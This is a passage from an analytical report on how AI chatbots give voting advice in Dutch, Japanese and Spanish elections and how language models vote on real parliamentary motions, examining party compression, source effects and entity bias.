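Prominence explains the results for JA21 less well. The chatbots recommended this conservative party, founded in 2020, surprisingly often, even though it had only one seat when the AP ran its test and received limited media coverage. This has at least three possible explanations, with different implications.

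One possible explanation is that the recommendations were often correct. JA21 wants less immigration, lower taxes and a smaller state, so it has a lot in common with the VVD, the SGP and parts of the PVV's programme. A perfect adviser asked to name three parties would list JA21 second or third for many right-wing voters. The press account doesn't include how often JA21 came first.

The chatbots may also have picked up recent news through web search. JA21 went from one seat to nine at the election, and current coverage could have shown that the party was rising. In that case, JA21 would not be an exception to the prominence explanation if prominence means being in the news that month.

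The explanation most relevant to compression is that JA21 is right-wing on both economics and culture, while the PVV, with its promises on health care, is not. A model that places everyone on a single left-right line should therefore rank JA21 above the PVV for a right-wing voter. But the PVV came first more often than any other party, so if the models did merge economics and culture, the PVV's fame must have outweighed JA21's closer match.

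The AP's results don't show whether the models merged economics and culture into a single dimension. The chatbots sent left-wing progressive voters to one party and right-wing conservative voters to another. They would do this if they placed voters on a single line between those two corners of the political map, but also if they treated the two dimensions separately and favoured a famous party in each corner. Voters in the other two corners are more informative. DENK, for example, combines left-wing economics with fairly traditional views on some family questions. A chatbot that sends DENK voters to GroenLinks-PvdA has given more weight to economics and discrimination, while one that sends them to the PVV has probably followed only their cultural answers.

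An earlier Dutch experiment counts against another possible explanation, that the chatbots recommended the parties closest to their own political leanings. In March 2023 a linguistics student named Van den Broek had ChatGPT fill in StemWijzer with its own answers, and Leiden University (2023) reported that these came closest to the Socialist Party, DENK and D66. They were furthest from JA21, BBB and Forum for Democracy, all on the right. The chatbots the AP tested almost never recommended DENK, often recommended JA21, and put the PVV first more often than any other party. ChatGPT had changed a great deal in the two and a half years between the tests, and the other three chatbots may have had different leanings. Still, a left-wing model that steered voters towards its own views would not produce the AP's results.

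The AP did not test the American-origin claim. It attributed the errors to the way chatbots work, including their use of outdated or incorrect information from the internet, and said that chatbots are so opaque that no one can find out why a voter gets a particular recommendation. Three of its four chatbots were American and one, Le Chat, was French. Separate results for Le Chat would allow a small comparison, but with only one European model, any difference could just as well come from its size or its search engine.

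### What happened at the election

Eight days after the AP published its warning, D66 won the election with 26 seats. It finished fewer than 30,000 votes ahead of the PVV, which also won 26. The CDA rose from 5 seats to 18. The chatbots' two favourites both lost seats. Together they won 46, or 31 per cent of the chamber, after receiving 55 per cent of the chatbots' first recommendations.

D66 and the CDA won 44 seats together, almost as many as the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, so a chatbot that leaned towards parties in proportion to their real support would have recommended both of them often. This counters one possible defence of the chatbots' advice, that a chatbot unsure about a voter may reasonably lean towards a large party because more people support it. The election result doesn't show that the chatbots are bad forecasters, because the AP never asked them for a forecast.

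Outdated training data may have been part of the problem. Before the election D66 had nine seats and the CDA five, so text from 2024 would have described them as minor parties. A model trained on that text might have reflected the 2023 election, when the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA came first and second. That would also explain why the CDA's rise in the polls had so little effect on the advice. It wouldn't explain the results for the VVD, which finished only one seat behind GroenLinks-PvdA in 2023.

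The chatbots also put D66 and the VVD first much less often than the parties they recommended most, and the CDA almost never. These three parties now form the cabinet, so someone who relied on the recommendations would have had a poor idea of which parties were likely to govern. The chatbots most often recommended the PVV, which the other major parties had already ruled out as a coalition partner.

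### Local parties disappear

The AP repeated its October test before the municipal elections of 18 March 2026, adding Claude to the original four chatbots. iBestuur, a Dutch magazine about digital government, summarised the result as chatbots ignoring local parties, and a headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page reports the same warning. *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), a briefing note for the interior minister, who was due to receive the new report on 12 March, describes the October test as the first of its kind.

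Local parties operate in only one or a few municipalities, and many have no connection to any national party. Together they won roughly a third of the vote in the previous municipal elections, in 2022. According to Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, fewer than 1 per cent of the chatbots' recommendations mentioned a specific local party. Beeble sells encrypted email and storage, and its article is a weak source for an exact number. The two Dutch headlines support the general finding but give no percentage.

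If the figure is right, the omission is more extreme than anything in the national test. It also has a simpler cause. The Netherlands has more than 300 municipalities, and a party that campaigns in only one may have little written about it beyond a basic website and some regional newspaper articles. Beeble suggests that the models default to national parties such as the VVD, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA because these have a larger online presence. This would happen even in a model trained on no text about the United States.

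Naming only national parties is a more serious fault if the chatbots were told where the voter lived, because they could then have searched for the list of candidates. A chatbot that isn't given the municipality cannot choose between hundreds of local parties, so naming only national ones is understandable, though it should ask where the voter lives. This problem did not arise in the national test, because every voter could choose from the same parties.

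AI voting aids built specifically for the municipal elections made different mistakes. Local media reported that some showed parties that did not exist and raised issues outside the council's powers, according to Ministerie van BZK. Most of this coverage concerned keus.nl, whose creator took the site offline and described it as an interesting experiment with AI that still had too many flaws. An invented party would improve a tool's score on a measure that only counts parties.

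### How many voters ask

Most Dutch voters surveyed before the 2025 election said they were unlikely to ask AI for voting advice. The University of Amsterdam and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, reported the survey.

| Age | Likely to ask AI | Might ask | Not likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

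This means roughly one person in ten was likely to ask. The survey measured intentions, and people often don't do what they say they are likely to do. On the other hand, someone who would never request voting advice may still ask a chatbot to explain the parties' climate plans and end up with fewer parties in mind.

Conventional voting aids reach many more people than chatbots. *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026* (Carmiggelt and van de Koppel, 2026) reports a survey of 3,963 eligible voters, carried out for the interior ministry after the municipal elections. In the weeks before the vote, 44 per cent had come across an online voting aid such as StemWijzer or Kieskompas. The share was 57 per cent among those aged 18 to 34 and 28 per cent among those aged 65 and over. The questionnaire did not offer AI as an answer, so the survey does not measure how many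 people used a chatbot as well as, or instead of, a voting aid.

Young adults are therefore the most likely to consult both kinds of tool, and many of them may be able to compare a chatbot's advice with a table of actual party positions. Those who use only the chatbot don't have this check, and even a small number of them could affect a close race. About 10.5 million people voted in October 2025, and a tenth of them is about a million. If 3 per cent of that group had switched to the PVV on a chatbot's advice, the PVV would have overtaken D66 as the largest party. Neither survey measured whether chatbot advice changed anyone's vote.

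## Chatbot voting advice in Japan and Spain

The Dutch chatbots mostly recommended the largest party on each side, and they could have done so by naming the parties that appear most often in their training data. That explanation fits Japan's general election of 8 February 2026 less well. Chatbots there recommended the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) to many left-leaning voters, though it holds roughly 0.9 per cent of the seats in the lower house, as Hall (2026) points out in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. They did so even on issues where a much larger party held the same position.

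### Voters with one opinion

Japan's prime minister had called the election at short notice, and the parties published their manifestos only days before the vote. Some voters turned to chatbots. According to Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election*, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun counted 4,700 election posts addressed to the chatbot Grok in January.

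In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested five models from three companies during the last week of the campaign. These were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which searched posts on X as well as the web. Each prompt, in Japanese, described a man or woman from an urban or rural part of one of eleven regions. Most prompts added one opinion, such as "Article 9 should be protected", on one of twelve issues. The model had to search the web and choose one of the eleven parties on the proportional ballot. The combinations made 1,100 profiles, and running them daily produced 36,300 queries.

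A voter with one opinion is much harder to match to a party than the voters in the Dutch test, whose profiles matched a party's positions on dozens of statements. Three parties opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution: the JCP, the left-populist Reiwa Shinsengumi and the small Social Democratic Party (SDP). A chatbot can reasonably recommend any of them to a voter who shares this view, and the result is odd only if it recommends the same one nearly every time.

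The voter's opinion changed the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while personal traits such as gender changed them by at most 7. The table shows how much more often the models recommended the JCP to voters who stated an opinion than to voters who stated none, from the least affected model to the most affected. The middle column shows how many parties, including the JCP, gave the same answer as the JCP when the Yomiuri asked about the issue.

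| Voter's opinion | Parties giving the JCP's answer | Change in JCP recommendations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 7 | +34 to +100 |
| Leave the constitution alone | 3 | +37 to +98 |
| Phase out nuclear power | 4 | +28 to +91 |
| Keep all seats in parliament | 3 | +17 to +82 |
| Allow separate surnames in marriage | 6 | +9 to +48 |
| Accept more foreign workers | 3 | −7 to +6 |
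| Scrap the consumption tax on food | 6 | −7 to +6 |

The most striking case is corporate donations, which seven of the eleven parties wanted to ban, including the nationalist Sanseito. The version of Grok with access to X still recommended the JCP to nearly every voter who supported a ban. The JCP has a special claim to this issue because it refuses corporate money itself and its newspaper broke the story of a large fundraising scandal in the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). The models may have been naming the party best known for each opinion.

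The last two rows show that left-leaning opinions did not always lead to a Communist recommendation. GPT-5 Mini recommended the conservative LDP to 77 per cent of the voters who wanted more foreign workers. Miyazaki and Hall had classed that opinion as left-wing, but their wording was about companies going bankrupt for lack of staff, and the model seems to have responded to the business argument. A model that only sorted opinions into left and right would not have recommended the LDP to these voters.

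Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes left-leaning voters as "overwhelmingly" directed to the JCP. That is true of some issues but too strong for all twelve together. If we add each model's average effect to the JCP's share among voters without an opinion, the JCP gets about 29 per cent of GPT-4o Mini's recommendations to left-leaning voters, 50 per cent of Gemini's, and around 60 per cent of those from GPT-5 Mini and both versions of Grok. Sixty per cent is still a large share for one party out of eleven, and it means that the effective number of parties in those models' advice to left-leaning voters was below 2.8.

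### Right-leaning voters and voters with no opinion

The LDP plays a similar but weaker role on the right. By the same calculation, it gets 31 to 45 per cent of the answers to right-leaning voters, depending on the model. The party recommended to these voters depended more on the issue. Grok recommended the LDP to almost everyone who wanted to amend the constitution, but hardly any model recommended it to people who wanted lower social insurance premiums or fewer seats in parliament.

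Two of the right-leaning opinions each matched only one party in the Yomiuri questionnaire, so the models' recommendations for voters with those opinions can be checked for errors. Only Nippon Ishin no Kai, a centre-right party also called Innovation, wanted to raise security spending above 2 per cent of GDP. The LDP wanted to keep it at about that level, yet the models recommended the LDP to between 69 and nearly 100 per cent of voters who wanted more than 2 per cent. Only Team Mirai, a new party, wanted to keep the current consumption tax rate, but the models recommended the LDP to between 13 and 68 per cent of voters who shared that view.

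The defence result may be less of an error than it looks, since the LDP has a reputation for being strong on defence and a party's questionnaire answer can be more cautious than its plans. The tax result is harder to justify. In both cases, chatbots recommended the largest party on the right to voters who matched a smaller one, much as they did with the PVV in the Netherlands.

Together, the LDP and the JCP received about 40 per cent of all answers from Gemini and GPT-4o Mini, and 55 to 58 per cent from the other three models. The Dutch figure for the top two parties was 56 per cent. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because half the opinions in the Japanese test were left-leaning and the JCP shares most of them. But the Japanese result is still a sign that the models' answers were compressed towards two parties. The effective number of parties over the whole experiment was at most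 5.3 out of eleven for the version of Grok without X.

Miyazaki and Hall did not include any centrist voters. The closest comparison is the control group, whose prompts gave only a gender and a place, but stating no opinion is different from holding moderate ones. In this group, GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok chose the LDP 41 to 50 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini usually refused to choose. Four of the five models recommended the JCP less than 2 per cent of the time. The models therefore did not generally favour the JCP, and recommended it more often only when the voter stated left-leaning opinions.

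GPT-5 Mini's refusals were also uneven. It refused 21 per cent of right-leaning voters, 16 per cent of left-leaning voters and about 38 per cent of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers. When it refused, the party it might have recommended lost that recommendation and no other party gained one.

### Were the sources responsible?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the JCP's success to which sources the models could access. The party publishes its daily newspaper, Shimbun Akahata ("Red Flag"), on an open website, while major Japanese news outlets try to block AI companies' crawlers. The JCP's site was among the three sites cited most often by GPT-5 Mini and by both versions of Grok.

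To test whether models recognise party material, Miyazaki and Hall had four of them label each of 30 web addresses as news or public relations, 100 times over. The addresses included newspapers, broadcasters and the news pages of all eleven parties. The models almost always labelled the newspapers and broadcasters correctly, but they sometimes labelled party pages as news. Akahata is a borderline case because it is a newspaper, with reporting and signed editorials, but belongs to a party.

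This makes the explanation plausible, but the citations don't fit it very well. Party websites were the most common type of source in 42 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's answers, while Grok relied mainly on national newspapers, which were supposed to be inaccessible. Yet both models recommended the JCP to about 60 per cent of left-leaning voters. If party websites were the main cause, GPT-5 Mini should have recommended the JCP much more often than Grok.

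The two versions of Grok allow a cleaner comparison because only their search tools differed. Access to X lowered the JCP's share of recommendations by 1.0 point and the LDP's by 1.4, and raised Reiwa's by 1.9. So adding this source spread the advice over more parties, but only slightly.

Turning off web search is a more direct test. Miyazaki and Hall did this on 11 March, a month after the election, with four of the original models. Left-leaning opinions still led to the JCP in all four. The effect became much weaker in Gemini and GPT-5 Mini but stayed the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. Six days later they repeated the comparison with the most powerful models then available:

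| Model | Effect of a left-leaning opinion on JCP recommendations, with search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +56 points | +60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | +46 points | +40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +43 points | +42 points |

The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to answer almost every time without search, so it has no usable figure.

Live search therefore can't be the main reason in most of these models. Stanford FSI says the results "are driven by which sources models can access", which is more than the experiment supports. The working paper's supplement describes the pattern as a structural feature of the models. The open website may still matter through pretraining. Akahata's articles have been free to collect for years, so they are probably well represented in pretraining data, and switching off search doesn't remove their influence there. Testing this would require models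 trained with and without the JCP's pages.

### Why the Communists?

In its simplest version, the prominence explanation predicts that models would name the biggest party on the voter's side, which for left-leaning voters was the Centrist Reform Coalition. But Centrist Reform didn't share all of the test's left-leaning opinions. It took no side on amending the constitution and somewhat favoured cutting seats in parliament, so the models were right not to recommend it to voters who opposed these changes. Corporate donations are a better test, because Centrist Reform wanted to ban them as clearly as the JCP did. Most of the models still strongly preferred the JCP, which is hard to explain by party size.

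The choice of the JCP is easier to explain by the amount of text about each party. Two older parties had merged to form Centrist Reform only weeks before the election, so its name can't have been in most of the models' training data. The JCP dates from 1922, while Reiwa, which won nine seats to the JCP's eight at the previous election, has existed only since 2019. A model that favoured the left-wing party with the most text in its training data would choose the JCP. But the amount of text about each party failed to explain why chatbots neglected the VVD in the Netherlands, so this explanation doesn't fit both countries either.

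Extremism is no better as an explanation, because the SDP's Yomiuri answers are, on average, slightly further left than the JCP's. The JCP's name could matter, since a model could infer the party's position from the word "Communist" alone.

The order of the parties in the prompt is another possible explanation. The prompt always listed the LDP first, the JCP fifth, Reiwa sixth and the SDP ninth. A model that picked the first good match on the list would choose the JCP over Reiwa and the SDP. In Kang's South Korean simulation, a set of changes that included moving a candidate to the top of the list greatly increased his vote. Shuffling the Japanese list would have been an easy way to test this explanation.

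The prompt required the models to choose exactly one party, so the answer format could account for much of the concentration without any American influence. An American template also doesn't obviously predict this pair of parties, since the United States has no large communist party and the nearest Japanese equivalent of the Democrats would be Centrist Reform. All the models came from American companies and all the prompts were in Japanese, so the experiment has no comparison that could test the American-origin claim.

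### Spain: most assistants decline

Before Spain's general election of 29 November 2026, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia (UOC) and the firm Science4Insights wrote 61 questions about the public's main concerns, such as which party handles immigration best. Without inventing voters, they put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, Google AI Mode and Google AI Overview in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Asking each chatbot every question once in each language comes to 1,464 queries.

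The chatbots recommended a party directly in 10.2 per cent of their answers, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). They offered a range of parties ordered by the user's priorities in another 7.7 per cent, and made no recommendation in 82.2 per cent. Grok recommended a party in 40.6 per cent of its answers and ChatGPT in 14.3 per cent. Claude and Gemini did so in fewer than 1 per cent.

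The 149 answers that recommended a party made 280 recommendations in total, nearly two each. The Socialists (PSOE) received 23.6 per cent of these, Sumar (now Frente Amplio) 16.1, the PP 15.7, Vox 10.4, Podemos 7.5 and all other parties 26.7. The effective number of parties recommended is about 8.1 if the last share was split among many small parties, and 7.1 if it went to as few parties as possible with none exceeding Podemos. Either figure is about twice the 3.56 for the new Spanish parliament.

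Several features of the test raise the effective number of parties recommended. Answers could name more than one party, which the Japanese prompt didn't allow. Three-quarters of the questions were in Catalan, Galician or Basque, languages in which regional parties are more likely to come up. Grok, which spread its recommendations fairly evenly, supplied about two-thirds of the 149 answers. ChatGPT gave the PSOE nearly half of its recommendations, so its own effective number is at most about four, though this is based on only about 35 answers.

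The recommendations leaned left. The PSOE, Sumar and Podemos together received 47 per cent, and the PP and Vox 26 per cent, although a poll reported in El Español's *Perfil de votantes* (2026) had the PP three points ahead and the right on course for a majority. A lean to the left is a different fault from compression, and an assistant can have one without the other. The lean may not have lasted, since Carbonell (2026), in *La IA vira cap a la dreta*, reported on 24 November that assistants favoured the PP when they did recommend a party. That report also lists Grok and ChatGPT as the most willing to choose and Gemini and Claude as the least, so it may describe a later round of the same research.

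### January, November and the four languages

The UOC team had run a first round from 9 to 11 January, with Copilot and Perplexity in place of Claude and the two Google search tools. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* reports that ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2 per cent of answers in that round, and Grok in 35.8 per cent. By November, ChatGPT's rate had fallen by two-thirds and Grok's had risen by five percentage points. OpenAI may have made ChatGPT more cautious, but the wording of the questions may also have contributed. The January questions all asked for a recommendation ("Which party should I vote for if my main concern is housing?"), while the examples from November ask which party is best on an issue.

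An assistant that won't recommend a party can still leave most parties out of its answers. In January, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT mentioned five parties per answer on average, but Copilot and Perplexity mentioned only two or three. Copilot and Perplexity were also among the assistants that almost never took a side, so their users got neutral answers that covered few of Spain's parties, which a study of recommendations alone would miss. The PP appeared in 96.3 per cent of answers. Vox also came up often, but the assistants rarely recommended it.

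Language affected how many parties the assistants mentioned, and which ones. Answers in Catalan mentioned 4.78 parties on average and those in Spanish 3.82. ERC and Junts came up more often in Catalan, EH Bildu and the PNV in Basque, and the BNG in Galician. This is sensible behaviour if the language is a clue to where the user lives, particularly as the researchers sent the questions through a connection that gave the assistants no user history or location (Sànchez Clivillé, 2026, *AI recommends you vote for Pedro Sánchez*).

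The UOC team asked no questions in English, so the difference between the Catalan and Spanish answers is little evidence for or against the American-origin claim. Catalan speakers simply have more parties to choose from than most Spaniards, and Catalan websites cover them more.

The researchers attributed the lean to the assistants' sources. Víctor Gil, one of the researchers, told Libertad Digital's *El peligroso sesgo de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) that nobody had programmed the assistants to favour a party and that their advice followed the media they drew on. In January the assistants cited Wikipedia most, followed by the newspaper El País and the broadcaster RTVE. They also consulted the PSOE's website more than the PP's, and Cristina Aced, another researcher, told Sànchez Clivillé that this directly influenced the recommendations. However, the Spanish team did not compare answers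 with and without search, a comparison that greatly weakened a similar argument in Japan.

### What the question leaves out

The Spanish study measures how willing assistants are to choose a party and which parties they choose by default. Its questions, such as which party is best on housing, contain no information about the person asking, so it can't show whether assistants would direct a Christian democrat to Vox or a moderate social democrat to Podemos. The Japanese experiment comes closer to real advice, but it gives only one of the voter's opinions, which isn't enough to identify someone who is left-wing on economics and traditional on culture. That takes a profile with several opinions, like those in the Dutch test.

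Prompt wording also has a large effect on refusals. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a party to Japanese voters once they had stated an opinion, but the prompt told it to write the party's name on the first line. In November, Claude almost never recommended a party in Spain. The model may have changed between the two studies, but the difference in refusal rates could also come from the instructions.

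A separate Spanish study did use invented voters and found that assistants differed both in the parties they recommended and in their willingness to give advice, according to El Salto's *Querida inteligencia artificial, ¿a quién voto?* (2026). On the day of Ecuador's presidential runoff in April 2025, Curvale asked five models whom to vote for. Llama refused outright, while DeepSeek predicted the winner and added a strategic voting recommendation. Because only two candidates remained, the Ecuadorian test is useful for comparing refusals but can't show whether models narrow a multiparty field to two.

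Atkinson and Saproza's German test better reflects ordinary voters because it used real people's views. Germans also had dedicated tools. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) describes Wahl.Chat, which appeared a few weeks before the 2025 election and uses the parties' own programmes to answer questions. A user can ask about the minimum wage and compare the parties' plans without first being matched with a party.

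## Models voting on real parliamentary motions

Some researchers have a model vote on motions that a parliament has already decided, then compare its votes with each party's. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, by Chen and colleagues (2026), does this with 2,701 motions from the Dutch lower house, 10,584 from the Norwegian parliament and 2,480 from the Spanish Congress. The comparison covers 15 Dutch, 9 Norwegian and 10 Spanish parties.

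A model's own votes are evidence about whether it learned politics as a single American left-right dimension. If it did, it should vote like an American liberal or an American conservative, taking the same side on both economic and cultural issues. The votes can't reveal whether the model leaves parties out, because they don't describe a party system.

### From votes to positions

A motion asks the government to do something or expresses a view. Chen and colleagues kept only the request, because the preamble argues for it and might sway the model. They prompted the model in Dutch, Norwegian or Spanish and told it to answer only "for" or "against". In the Spanish test it could also abstain, as members of the Congress can.

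The next step converts votes into positions on the two scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), economic left-right and GAL-TAN. This requires finding a weight for each motion on each scale, so that the parties' votes reproduce the scores experts gave them. For example, support for a motion to cut taxes on profits should move a voter to the right on the economic scale, while a motion that every party backs should have no effect.

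Ordinary regression can't determine a unique set of weights because, with thousands of motions and at most fifteen parties, infinitely many sets fit perfectly. Partial least squares regression avoids this problem by combining the motions into a few summary scores that vary as closely as possible with the expert positions. Principal component analysis, a more familiar method, would instead find the biggest division in the votes themselves, which in many parliaments is between government and opposition.

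Chen and colleagues fitted the weights on the parties alone and then applied them to the models' votes. As a check, they left out one party at a time and predicted its position from the rest, which recovered 81 to 97 per cent of the variation in the expert scores. This is a good result for parties but less reassuring for language models, because other parties usually vote much like the one left out, whereas a model may vote in a pattern that no party follows.

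| Country | Where the models landed | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 4 to 6 on left-right, 5 to 6 on GAL-TAN | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA, DENK | PVV, Forum for Democracy |
| Norway | Further left and more culturally liberal, near Labour and the parties to its left | Red, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
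| Spain | On a diagonal line, nearest to the PSOE, ERC and Junts | Left-wing parties | PP, Vox |

### Do the two axes merge?

The Dutch placements don't show the American pairing of left-wing economics with cultural liberalism. On economics, the models are close to D66 and Volt. On the cultural axis, which runs from 0 to 10, D66, Volt, GroenLinks-PvdA and the Party for the Animals score 1 to 2, while the models score 5 to 6, close to DENK, the ChristenUnie and the CDA. Chen and colleagues describe the models in all three countries as culturally "liberal-progressive", which is hard to reconcile with the Dutch scores at or just above the middle of the scale.

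The models' votes therefore put them near DENK and the CDA, two parties that chatbots almost never recommended in the Dutch regulator's test. The two studies tested different models, but the mismatch is one more reason to doubt that chatbots simply steer voters towards their own views.

Unfortunately, a position in the middle is also what a model gets if its votes contain no political information. Suppose it approves a share $s$ of the motions regardless of what they propose. Its expected position on either axis is

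$$\text{position} = c + (2s - 1)\,W$$

where $c$ is the position that the mapping gives to someone who abstains on everything and $W$ is the sum of all the motions' weights on that axis. A model that tosses a coin has $s = 0.5$ and lands at $c$, which will usually be somewhere among the moderate parties.

Some of the models often showed little preference for one answer over the other. Chen and colleagues measured how much more probable a model's chosen answer was than the alternative, on a scale from 0.5 (no preference) to 1. The GPT models were nearly always close to 1, but Llama 2 was often much lower, especially on the Dutch and Spanish motions. Mistral failed to give a usable answer to 15 per cent of the Dutch motions. The small models' moderate Dutch scores may therefore be partly noise. The GPT models' answers were not random, though a model can also be close to 1 because it approves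 almost everything.

In Norway, the models' votes were closer to those of parties that are both left-wing and culturally liberal. This is consistent with an American grouping of opinions, but equally consistent with the ordinary views of the Norwegian left. If the models applied the same grouping everywhere, it should have appeared in the Netherlands too.

The Spanish diagonal looks more like a merging of the economic and cultural axes, since the models' positions on the two change together. But each model supplies only one point, so the diagonal shows that models which differ on economics also differ on culture. It doesn't show that any single model infers one position from the other.

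The positions of Spanish parties could produce the diagonal on their own. Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, describe Vox as decisively further right on economics than the PVV. Spain's most traditional party is therefore also on the economic right, whereas the PVV breaks that pattern in the Netherlands. If most parties lie along a diagonal, the motions that separate left from right on economics also separate liberals from traditionalists. The mapping then gives those motions similar weights on both axes and places almost any voter near the diagonal. The data include only ten parties, and only a few exceptions, such as the PNV, provide evidence for placing a voter anywhere else.

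The formula above also allows a more mundane explanation. If the models differ mainly in how readily they approve motions, $s$ changes from model to model while $c$ and $W$ stay the same, and their positions fall on a straight line regardless of their leanings on taxes or abortion. This would be easy to check by comparing each model's place on the line with the share of motions it approved, but until someone does, the diagonal is weak evidence for merged axes.

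The map also has no axis for how much power Madrid should have. ERC and Junts differ on economics but both want Catalan independence, and a model's closeness to them on this map doesn't measure its view of independence. Two axes are better than one, but the researchers' own instrument still compresses Spanish politics.

A more direct test of whether a model merges the economic and cultural axes would show it how a party voted on economic motions and ask it to predict the party's votes on cultural ones. A model that places parties on a single left-right axis should mispredict the PVV's votes, and probably DENK's.

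### The habit of approving

The agreement scores are simpler than the map because they count how often a model and a party voted the same way. They also make the models look much more left-wing than the map does. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, sorts most Dutch parties into left-wing, right-wing and far-right blocs. Of the Dutch parties in the table, the four with the highest agreement scores are all in the left-wing bloc, and the two with the lowest are in the far-right bloc.

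One reason for the difference is that agreement counts every motion equally, including the many that have little to do with ideology, so it is sensitive to how often each party votes yes. If one party votes for 70 motions out of 100 and another for 40, a model that votes for every motion agrees with the first on 70 and the second on 40. It therefore appears to favor the first party, regardless of the motions' content.

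In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 resolutions that the United Nations General Assembly had adopted without unanimity. GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of them, and it agreed most with Timor-Leste, which also votes yes on nearly everything. The models' positions were far from those of the United States. For GPT-5, this apparent opposition is largely a tendency to vote yes, because it supported 96.1 per cent of the resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia backed, almost the same as its overall rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more selective, supporting 65.2 per cent of those resolutions and 77.8 per cent overall.

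This habit could inflate the Dutch left's scores. The Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA and DENK were in opposition throughout the period of the Dutch motions, 2022 to 2024, and opposition parties have more reason to support motions that press the government to act. But the models agreed least with Forum for Democracy, which was also in opposition throughout, and the PVV, which was in opposition until July 2024. So the content of the motions must have mattered, and a real lean to the left is likely, though the agreement scores alone don't show how large it is.

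Rewording the prompt barely changed these patterns. In the Dutch and Norwegian tests, Chen and colleagues replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose", and reversed their order. The smaller models changed some of their votes and the GPT models changed very few, but the overall placements hardly moved. The Norwegian and Spanish national models also fit the pattern.

### Naming the party behind a motion

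A second experiment tests what the models associate with each party. Chen and colleagues gave them the same motions again, now adding that a particular party had proposed them, and repeated this for every party in the parliament. The text of the motion stayed the same, so a changed vote is a sign of *entity bias*, a change caused only by naming the party. They measure it with an index:

$$\mathrm{EBI}_l(x) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(R_l(x,i) - R_l(-,i)\bigr)\right) \times 100\%$$

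Here $R_l(x,i)$ is model $l$'s vote on motion $i$ when the prompt names party $x$, and $R_l(-,i)$ is its vote when the prompt names no party. A vote of 1 means "for" and 0 means "against", and $n$ is the number of motions.

Suppose a model votes for six of ten motions when no proposer is named. When the same motions are attributed to the PVV, it votes against three of those six and for one it had opposed. The net change is −3 + 1 = −2 votes out of ten, which gives an index of −20 per cent. Three changes in each direction would give an index of zero even though six votes had changed, so it helps that Chen and colleagues also report the positive and negative changes separately.

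Naming a right-wing party made most models less supportive of motions. This happened with the VVD, the SGP, the PVV and Forum for Democracy in the Netherlands, the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and the PP and Vox in Spain. The effect was clearest in Llama 3 and the GPT models, and for GPT-4o mini it was strong in all three countries. Increases in support for left-wing parties were smaller and less consistent. Llama 2's support rose for several Dutch left-wing parties, but also for the farmers' party BBB and for every party in Spain.

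Part of the imbalance between losses and gains may be arithmetic. A model that already approves 90 of 100 motions can lose up to 90 approvals when the prompt names a party, but it can gain only ten. But this doesn't explain why the losses were concentrated on the right.

The three parties that got the same treatment have very different politics. The VVD is a secular liberal party that has led governments, the SGP wants the state to follow the Bible, and the PVV campaigns against Islam. A model that penalizes motions from all three is probably responding to something they share in its training text, and the obvious candidate is that writers place them all on the right. This is the best sign in the voting data that models sort parties into sides. It would be stronger if the penalty were the same size for each party, because a graded penalty would mean that the model distinguishes between them.

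Two other readings are possible. The prompts attributed every motion to every party, which made many of them implausible, such as those in which the PVV called for more asylum places. A model might reject such a motion because something about it seems off. Real parties also consider who proposed a motion, and a member of parliament who distrusts the PVV may look for a hidden purpose in its motions. Some exceptions to the pattern were also unrelated to left and right. Mistral turned against nearly every Norwegian party, and DeepSeek against nearly every Spanish one. For those models, naming any party seems to have been enough to reduce support for a motion.

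### Newer models and concrete decisions

GPT-4o mini, one of the newest models Chen and colleagues tested, dates from 2024. Most of the others are small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). For *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Joel Barmettler had eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, vote on 48 Swiss national referendum proposals from 2021 to 2026, then compared their votes with six parties' recommendations. A ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused nearly every time.

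The models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right, in five cases with Die Mitte ("The Centre"). On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 percentage points more than with the Social Democrats, whereas on a Swiss voting-aid questionnaire they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte.

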